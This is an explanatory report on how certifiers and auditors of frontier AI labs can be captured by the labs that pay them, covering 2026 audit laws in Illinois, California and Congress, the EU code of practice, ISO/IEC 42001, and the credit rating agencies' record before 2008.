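# Preventing the capture of AI certifiers by the labs they certify

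## What certifiers and accreditors do, and how a certifier is captured

A certifier is a body outside a firm that judges whether the firm's product or practices meet a standard. Credit raters do this for bonds, classification societies for ships, laboratories for toys and accounting firms for company accounts. Buyers, investors, insurers and governments rely on these judgments because they can't inspect everything themselves. The firm often chooses its certifier and pays for the work. Under this client-pays model, a certifier that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient with them. Firms have captured a certifier when this leniency becomes lasting.

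The problem matters for AI because several recent laws and bills rely on private certifiers to check whether frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, manage serious risks. Most of these laws and bills let the lab choose and pay its certifier.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared thirteen audit schemes, mostly American, ten of which used third parties. In six of the ten, including those for children's products, organic food and company accounts, the audited firm chose and paid a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing-home inspection, the regulator chose a public agency to do the audit. None of the ten had a regulator choose a private auditor.

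### From the standard to the certificate

A company might, for example, want a certificate for its information security. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, write the standard, ISO/IEC 27001. A certifier examines the company and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. An accreditor licenses, designates or accredits certifiers and can withdraw that status. The company's customers will never see its servers, so they have only the certificate to judge its security by.

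Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, then the international forum for accreditors; many certifiers seek it anyway, as outside confirmation that they are competent. One body can also hold more than one role. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) notes that the owner of a certification scheme can be a government authority, a trade association or a certifier.

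That document defines the terms used throughout the field. Certification is a third party's statement, based on a decision, that something meets specified requirements. An audit precedes certification and consists of gathering relevant information and assessing it objectively against requirements set in advance. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Neither certification nor accreditation is by itself a legal guarantee.

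People who test AI systems more often speak of evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. An evaluation might show that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks without anyone deciding whether 40% is acceptable. A certifier has to make that decision, and needs a standard to make it.

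Certification also needs a real third party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside body that acts on a firm's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, as if the firm had checked itself. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that, in practice, an audit may function no differently from a self-audit if the firm selects the auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine, and little happens afterwards. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be independent on paper but lose its impartiality because it needs the firm to renew its contract.

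### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulators. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as a process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Economists who study certifiers have tended to use a narrower definition. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) uses the term to mean that a certifier takes bribes for favourable verdicts.

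For certifiers, capture is better defined more broadly, as a lasting bias in a certifier's judgments toward the interests of the firms it certifies. This definition doesn't require intent or bad faith, because fees can bias a certifier that no client has ever pressured.

The visible symptom of capture is the false pass, in which a certifier approves something that does not meet the standard. Incompetent certifiers also issue false passes, but they can be expected to fail some good products too, whereas a captured certifier's mistakes favour the client. Capture also differs from fraud, which is knowing deception and can consist of a single act. Capture can lead to fraud, but it can also persist for years without any.

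Real cases blur these distinctions. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that falsely certified the accounts of the energy company Enron, took no direct bribes, but it allegedly got lucrative side contracts in return for its favourable verdicts. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unsound tests for BSE (mad cow disease). Strausz reports that observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, though the producers knew the testing was sloppy. The case appears to involve both carelessness and capture.

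Capture is easy to allege but hard to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would in time come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, adds that there are still no agreed measurements or warning signs of capture. For certifiers, the best evidence comes from having somebody repeat the test to check whether the verdict was correct.

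### Routes to capture

Client fees are the most direct route to capture. Charging the same fee whatever the verdict helps, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because an auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. The chance to sell the client other services adds to the pressure. Raji and colleagues cite research on private garages that test car emissions, which found that garages with more chances to sell the driver other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits.

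A client's freedom to switch certifiers can matter even where the fee is small. Certifier shopping means seeking out the certifier most likely to pass you, or leaving one that will not. According to other work that Raji and colleagues review, car owners are significantly less likely to return to a testing station that failed their vehicle, so lenient stations gain customers. A client can influence a certifier without leaving, because the certifier knows that the client could. Issuer-pays credit rating has the same structure, because the seller of a bond chooses and pays its rater.

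Weak supervision lets a certifier's bias toward the labs persist. An accreditor may have too few staff to review finished work, or may check a certifier's paperwork but never its verdicts. If it depends on fees from the certifiers it accredits, it has the same client-pays problem they have. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke credentials. Because they worry that this body could be captured too, they would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its board.

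Dependence on the industry as a whole is harder to see than dependence on one client, because it doesn't require any single firm to be able to punish the reviewer. A levy on all firms removes the individual client's hold but leaves the reviewer dependent on the industry's goodwill. Reviewers can also depend on the industry for access and computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's idea of "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects the paper examined, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources never had more than partial independence. This is evidence of dependence, but the study did not set out to measure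 whether that dependence changed any verdict.

The last route to capture is shared staff. Certifiers and firms recruit from the same small pool, so a reviewer may be judging former colleagues or a future employer. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts also hold equity in the companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which staff must wait out before moving between a certifier and a firm it certifies. Here too, capture is suspected more often than it is proven. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They say only that capture is plausible in that case.

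### When leniency pays

A simple inequality helps in thinking about all of this. A certifier gains by leniency when

V > d × L

where V is the future income that depends on pleasing the client, d is the chance that a false pass is found out, and L is the loss to the certifier if it is. This is a teaching device, and nobody has measured its terms for AI. It boils down a family of economic models that ask whether a certifier's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it honest.

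*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents such a model for credit rating agencies. In the model, reputation disciplines a rater only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than the complex products it is tempted to rate laxly. Once those products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the rater is lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings with certainty. In the inequality, V includes income from the complex products, and L includes the rater's other income, which a scandal would destroy.

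Strausz's model shows the trade-off in more detail. In each period a new producer arrives with a good whose quality lies between 0 and 1. The producer knows the quality, and buyers learn it only after use. The certifier charges a price p and spends c on each honest test. If buyers catch one false certificate, they never trust the certifier again. Honest certification survives if

[δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

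The left side is the value today of all future honest profits. Profit in each period is demand, 1 − 2p, times the margin, p − c, and δ is the weight the certifier gives to next period's money. On the right side, 1 − p is the most that a producer of poor goods would pay for a top certificate, and λ is the fraction of that payment's value that reaches the certifier. λ is 1 for an efficient bribe and lower for indirect favours like those in the Andersen case.

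Suppose testing costs nothing and the certifier charges 0.25, the price that earns it the most. It earns 0.125 per period if it is honest and could take a bribe of up to 0.75, or six periods' profit, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If favours are worth half as much as cash, a δ of 0.75 is enough. A certifier with more future business has more to lose, so in this model honesty is easiest to sustain under a monopoly. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want a broad pool of auditors, partly to encourage better methods and avoid a single point of failure. Strausz's result depends on buyers always learning the truth after use, which is a strong assumption for AI.

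Some invented numbers illustrate the simple version. A lab pays its certifier $10 million a year, and the certifier expects to keep the contract for five more years if it stays friendly, so V is $50 million. There is a 10% chance that a false pass comes to light, which would cost the certifier $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $20 million, which is less than V, so the certifier is better off financially if it is lenient.

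Each safeguard changes one of the terms (figures in millions of dollars):

| What changes | V | d × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10% × 200 = 20 | Yes |
| A third party assigns the work, leaving one year's fees at stake | 10 | 10% × 200 = 20 | No |
| Back-checks or a second certifier make discovery likelier | 50 | 30% × 200 = 60 | No |
| Liability and loss of licence make discovery costlier | 50 | 10% × 600 = 60 | No |

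In a back-check, someone other than the certifier repeats part of its work to see whether the result was accurate. Changing who pays the certifier also affects V. So does rotation, a rule that makes the certifier or its lead staff stop serving a client after a set period.

Because d and L multiply, penalties do little when discovery is rare. If the chance of discovery were 1% instead of 10%, L would have to exceed $5 billion to make honesty more profitable. Few certifiers could lose that much. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors typically have far less capital than AI developers or insurers. Since a firm can't lose more than it has, raising a fine beyond that amount has no effect, and only V and d are left to change.

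### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality describes a certifier that deliberately weighs its incentives, but many don't. Brundage and colleagues warn of "conscious or unconscious bias" toward the client when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. An auditor who sincerely believes that a friendly client's evidence is good enough isn't weighing V against anything. Higher penalties may not change that auditor's judgment, but ending the relationship or getting a second opinion might.

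Raters can also put in too little effort. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models a rater whose effort nobody else can observe. In the model, some rating errors result from low effort, and these errors are more common when raters compete and when the product is new. Concern for reputation can also fail to make ratings accurate. A VoxEU column argues that a rating agency can care a good deal about its reputation without caring whether its ratings are reliable. An agency can protect its reputation by repeating what everyone already believes.

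The gap that matters most for AI is honest error where no agreed test exists. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI systems. Two careful certifiers could therefore disagree about the same model without either being captured. The lack of agreed criteria also makes it easier for a captured certifier to avoid detection. It is very hard to show that a pass was false if nobody has settled what a pass requires, so d stays low whatever penalty the law attaches to L.

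## The rules for certifying frontier AI in 2026

No American law yet requires a frontier lab to have an outsider check how it manages serious risks. The first such requirement takes effect in Illinois in January 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, Connecticut has authorised a pilot, Virginia has ordered a study, and members of Congress are promoting rival bills. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice accept outside evaluation of some models, and any company can already seek accredited certification of how it manages AI. Nearly all of these schemes let the lab choose its own certifier, but they differ in what the certifier assesses and who, if anyone, supervises the certifier.

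### A yearly audit in Illinois

The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Each of these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own written protocol for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. From 2028, each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met these duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins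 Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, contrasts this audit requirement with the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which only require a lab to describe how it uses third parties.

The act has two main conflict-of-interest rules. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. These rules stop a lab from giving its auditor shares or a bonus for a pass, but not from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The audit report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts, but the act doesn't expressly forbid them.

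Illinois has no accreditor for these auditors. The act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but nobody has to approve the auditor before it starts work. In practice, the lab is the first to judge whether its auditor is qualified.

The auditor also has a narrow question to answer, which is whether the lab did what the law and its own framework require. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a lab with lax risk thresholds could pass an honest audit. But a narrow question has clearer answers. If an auditor misses that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run before release, the mistake is identifiable.

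The lab must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may restrict note-taking and copying and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. These restrictions help protect trade secrets and model security but leave fewer records for anyone who later wants to repeat the auditor's work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit provisions don't give either office a right to demand the unredacted report.

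Supporters of the law rely partly on reputation to keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors to large accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The collapse shows how much an auditor can lose, but the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

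### Registered auditors and designated verifiers in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create a state framework for AI auditing (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a special status for qualified auditors, called an independent verification organization (IVO). AB 1405 creates a public registry for a wider group of auditors.

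Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the status. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. An IVO may take payment from that company at "reasonable market rates" but may not accept terms that tie payment to the result. The market-rate condition is useful because an inflated fee can buy leniency just as a bonus can. But the law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one lab, and it has no rule on rotation or central assignment.

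SB 813 explicitly allows developers to build or deploy AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing any audit. A lab that dislikes a strict IVO can therefore switch to another or stop using one.

The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards and develop criteria. The engineers know things that state officials don't, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet. The agency makes the final decision. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, so two IVOs could test the same lab in different ways. Unless the agency narrows those differences, labs will be able to shop for a lenient certifier.

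Some descriptions of SB 813 still reflect earlier, quite different versions of the bill. One version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted law contains no such presumption. An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. Dropping the presumption probably reduced the danger of capture, because labs have more reason to seek out a lenient certifier when a certificate protects them from lawsuits.

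Legislators made further cuts in August 2026, removing a proposed state AI safety commission and provisions for state-written minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes but still considered a California-specific framework for IVOs premature.

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. Registration mostly requires auditors to disclose information, including their contact details, accreditations and operating procedures. The law doesn't require the agency to test auditors' competence before registering them, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

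The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not audit a system or process that it materially helped to design, develop, implement or operate for the client.
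- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- People who worked for the client in the past 12 months may not audit matters for which they had material responsibility there.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law dropped this restriction, so an auditor can take a job at the lab immediately after auditing it. The remaining cooling-off period applies only to people moving from the lab to the auditor.

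AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as having met its independence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. This avoids two overlapping sets of rules, and the accountants' code already covers independence in depth. It also means a state body created to regulate accountants would have to judge misconduct in audits of frontier AI.

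Supervision under AB 1405 depends heavily on complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may investigate an auditor and remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem. But the law doesn't require routine inspections or back-checks. The auditor gives its report to the client and has no general duty to send it to the state. Without a whistleblower or a visible accident, a false pass could easily go unnoticed.

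### A pilot in Connecticut and a study in Virginia

Connecticut's pilot became law as part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). According to a summary for the General Assembly, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification bodies, and a public policy institute will evaluate the program and make recommendations. The pilot replaced a substantially similar plan in another bill. That plan was meant to evaluate whether third parties could ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a summary of it for the General Assembly. The pilot therefore covers much more than catastrophic risk, and the companies that take part may not be frontier labs.

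Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, described the idea behind the pilot in a statement published by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model: government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether companies achieve them, and companies opt in because they value being verified. Voluntary participation makes the scheme easier to start, but it also gives the verifiers a reason to keep participation attractive, which could make them reluctant to fail companies.

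Virginia has not created any certifiers yet. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is the most detailed federal plan for private certifiers. It would require two different outside reviews.

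The first is a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The conflict rules are almost the same as in Illinois. The auditor and developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. The auditor wouldn't need a licence.

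The second review applies only to very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. The IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard means weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. An IVO could justify a wide range of verdicts under it, so a lenient one would be hard to expose.

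A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Regulations would require them to report their funding sources and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromised its independence and, in some cases, if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

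It isn't clear how an IVO could depend on fees from AI labs and still be independent of the AI industry. Probably only a handful of companies would meet the threshold for very large developers, so one contract might provide much of an IVO's income. The bill leaves this problem to the regulations. It doesn't cap the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client. Its rules for compliance audits ban result-based pay, but its rules for IVOs don't, although the Under Secretary could add such a ban.

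The FRONTIER Act's audit and verification sections have no rotation rule, and the developer chooses its IVO. The nearest thing to central assignment is the Under Secretary's proposed power to require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed IVO to produce one, to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If officials used this power to send in a different IVO, the first would know that another might repeat its work. The bill doesn't require a different IVO for the extra assessment or say who would pay for it.

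Several reporting rules are stronger than those in Illinois. The IVO would have to send a report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unwelcome report. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Officials could also request the full report and supporting materials.

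The liability rules, by contrast, weaken an IVO's incentive to be careful. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would face a high burden of proof. An IVO that carelessly passed an unsafe model could lose its licence but would seldom have to pay damages.

The bill's drafters evidently saw independence as an unsettled problem. They would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity, how independent they are and what threatens that independence. These reports could reveal that two firms did all the work or that one lab supplied most of an IVO's revenue, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to act to change either.

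### Rival federal plans

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, independent verification and related matters, and it was aimed at statutes such as the Illinois act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the revised version of late 2026 would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. A state could then keep a stricter audit rule, but certifiers in different states might have to apply different standards.

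The SAFE AI Act, a rival discussion draft covered in the same article, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would have no contract with the lab to lose, so the draft avoids the conflict of interest that arises when labs pay their certifiers. Evaluators could still be captured, because officials who work inside a company for long periods may come to see things its way, and some may hope it will hire them.

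The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessors but doesn't define independence. A lab could therefore describe a long-standing contractor as an outside assessor, even if the contractor got most of its income from that lab.

### External evaluation under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree that qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test these models.

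A developer may skip external evaluation in two main cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. The second is when it has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified, so it has some control over whether the search succeeds.

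Under the code, the evaluators supply test results but do not certify anything. The developer itself decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, using these results. Notified bodies, the private certifiers that approve many products under EU law, have no role in approving general-purpose models.

The AI Act itself provides a stronger check. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the office needs to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. A public authority, not the lab, then chooses the evaluator. But this power is for particular investigations, and most models could reach the market without such an evaluation.

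### Certificates for AI management systems

Labs can already get a certificate without waiting for any of these laws. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification follows the same steps as for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and the certifier then returns for regular surveillance audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001.

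A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. Published in 2025, it supplements the general international rules for bodies that certify management systems with requirements specific to AI, including requirements for auditors' competence. National accreditors can use it to assess whether a certifier is fit to issue 42001 certificates. The general rules forbid certifiers from selling management-system consultancy and describe client fees as a potential threat to impartiality. They still let clients pay their certifiers, and rely on the certifiers to identify and manage the threat under the accreditor's supervision.

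An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation has a working process for identifying and handling AI risks in the part of its business that the certificate covers. This has some value, since a lab without clear responsibilities or records would struggle to manage a dangerous model. But the certifier doesn't test whether a model can evade its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and the standard doesn't set a level of danger at which a lab must stop. One lab might refuse to release any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, while another might accept that risk if it expects few people to misuse the model. Both could be certified if they documented their criteria and followed their procedures.

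Certifying that a model is safe would be technically harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure reliably what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. Accrediting the certifier can't fix that, because an accreditor can only check a certifier against methods that exist.

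Management-system certificates may still become more important under the new state laws. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider international standards and, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit rules. That could save labs from repeating similar audits, but it could also lead the agency to accept evidence that a lab keeps good paperwork when the public expects evidence about the model.

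### Who selects, pays and supervises

Apart from Connecticut's pilot, the schemes with standing rules for private certifiers or evaluators compare as follows.

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Who supervises the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Lab | Lab; never by result | No licensing body |
| California SB 813, voluntary | Lab, from designated IVOs | Lab, at market rates; never by result | Government Operations Agency |
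| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Audited company | Audited company, reasonable pay | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced: compliance audit | Lab | Lab; never by result | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced: IVO assessment | Lab, from licensed IVOs | Lab, by implication | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Lab | Lab, by implication | No licensing body; the AI Office supervises the lab |
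| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | Lab | Lab | Accreditor, using ISO/IEC 42006 |

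## Credit rating agencies paid and chosen by the issuer

Credit rating agencies have worked for half a century under the client-pays model that most of the AI schemes have adopted. Their record is unusually informative because economists can compare ratings with whether borrowers later repaid or defaulted.

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the scale of Standard & Poor's (S&P), the safest debt gets AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB and lower grades. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three steps, called notches. Debt rated BBB− or above is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings in the United States and collect 90% of the revenue, by some accounts cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial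 Crisis* (2011).

### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds. No regulator used his grades, and they rested largely on public information. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied. Investors evidently found the grades useful, and for decades rating agencies made their money by selling ratings to investors.

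Regulators then began to use ratings in their rules. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules used ratings to limit what insurers, pension funds, brokers and money market funds could hold, or to set how much capital they needed. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to designate "nationally recognized" agencies whose ratings counted for such purposes. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, ratings can affect demand for a bond under rules like these even if they convey no information about its risk. An issuer needs the rating to sell to certain buyers, even if those buyers don't believe it.

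Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In a 2010 history of the industry, the economist Lawrence White suggests several reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating manual without paying for it. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had shaken investors, so issuers were keener to prove they were sound. The agencies may also have realised that issuers would pay for a grade that regulated buyers required. No single explanation is certain, but after the change the agencies' customers were issuers, who wanted high ratings rather than accurate ones.

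### How a mortgage bond reached AAA

The change mattered most for mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a share of the payments on thousands of home loans. Suppose a bank pools $1 billion of mortgages and divides the claims on them into slices, or tranches. The top slice, worth $800 million, is paid first. The lower slices, worth $200 million, absorb losses first, so investors in the top slice lose nothing until losses pass $200 million. Before rating the top slice AAA, an agency must decide how large the lower slices need to be. If one agency requires 20% of the pool and another requires 25%, the bank can sell $50 million more AAA debt by choosing the first. The bank makes more money that way because AAA buyers accept the lowest interest.

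Before 2008 the bank arranging a deal would send data on the loans and a proposed set of slices to two or three agencies. At each agency an analyst ran the loans through a model that estimated future losses, then told the bank what cushion a AAA rating would need. The bank could dispute the assumptions or try another agency. It hired the agencies whose terms it liked, and an agency it passed over earned little or nothing. Investors normally didn't learn what that agency had thought of the deal. If the top slice still fell short of AAA, the bank could enlarge the cushion, replace some loans or buy insurance until the slice qualified. A committee at the agency then voted on the rating, the agency published it, and the bank paid the fee.

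Adjusting a deal to meet the agency's requirements was legitimate in itself, just as it is for an architect to change a plan to meet the fire code. But banks had no reason to make the cushion larger than the agency required, so deals clustered just above the minimum, and any leniency or error in setting that minimum affected many securities at once.

Banks then repackaged the lower slices of mortgage securities, often those rated BBB, into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into new slices. The securities firms argued that pooling many BBB slices would spread the risk, and the agencies agreed, believing that if one slice failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that about 80% of the new slices had received AAA ratings.

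Griffin and Tang (2012) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that CDO designers also had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. An issuer that couldn't agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Many prospectuses made the sale of the notes conditional on particular ratings from particular agencies.

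The agencies felt pressure to win business. In a 2004 email obtained by Senate investigators, an S&P employee wrote that the agency had lost a huge deal to Moody's because the two had demanded very different cushions. Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P* reported that the investigators also found managers had threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's revenue from structured products such as these rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total revenue that year. The model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet predicts that reputation will stop restraining a rater in this situation.

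Supervision did little to offset this conflict of interest. A 2006 law let the SEC register and examine rating agencies but barred it from overseeing the substance of their models. The SEC could ask whether an agency had a conflict-of-interest policy, but not whether a 20% cushion against losses was enough.

In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began reversing their ratings of subprime mortgage securities. They eventually cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on those from 2006 and 2007 to junk, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 structured-finance tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

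### Shopping among honest raters

Published ratings can be too high even if every analyst is honest, as Skreta and Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, with some random error. The issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the most favourable. Investors do not allow for the estimates that the issuer withheld.

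Some simple arithmetic shows how large the bias can be. Let q be the asset's true quality and σ the typical size (the standard deviation) of an agency's error. If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors and the issuer publishes the better rating, the average published rating is

q + σ/√π, or about q + 0.56σ

With three agencies it is about q + 0.85σ. In notches, the average inflation looks like this.

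| Typical error of an honest agency | Issuer must publish one agency's rating | Issuer picks the best of two | Issuer picks the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a notch | 0 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Two notches | 0 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

The table shows why complexity matters so much in the model. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond from a large, old company, so the issuer gains little by consulting several. They disagree more about a novel mortgage product, and the issuer can gain a notch or more by choosing the highest rating, even if every agency is honest. Adding another honest agency makes the bias worse. The same bias would affect any certificate whose holder may consult several certifiers and keep the failures private, and it would be strongest where assessment methods are least settled.

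Investors who knew about ratings shopping could correct for it by treating a missing rating as bad news. This would protect them from overpaying, but it wouldn't help where a regulation is based only on the published grade.

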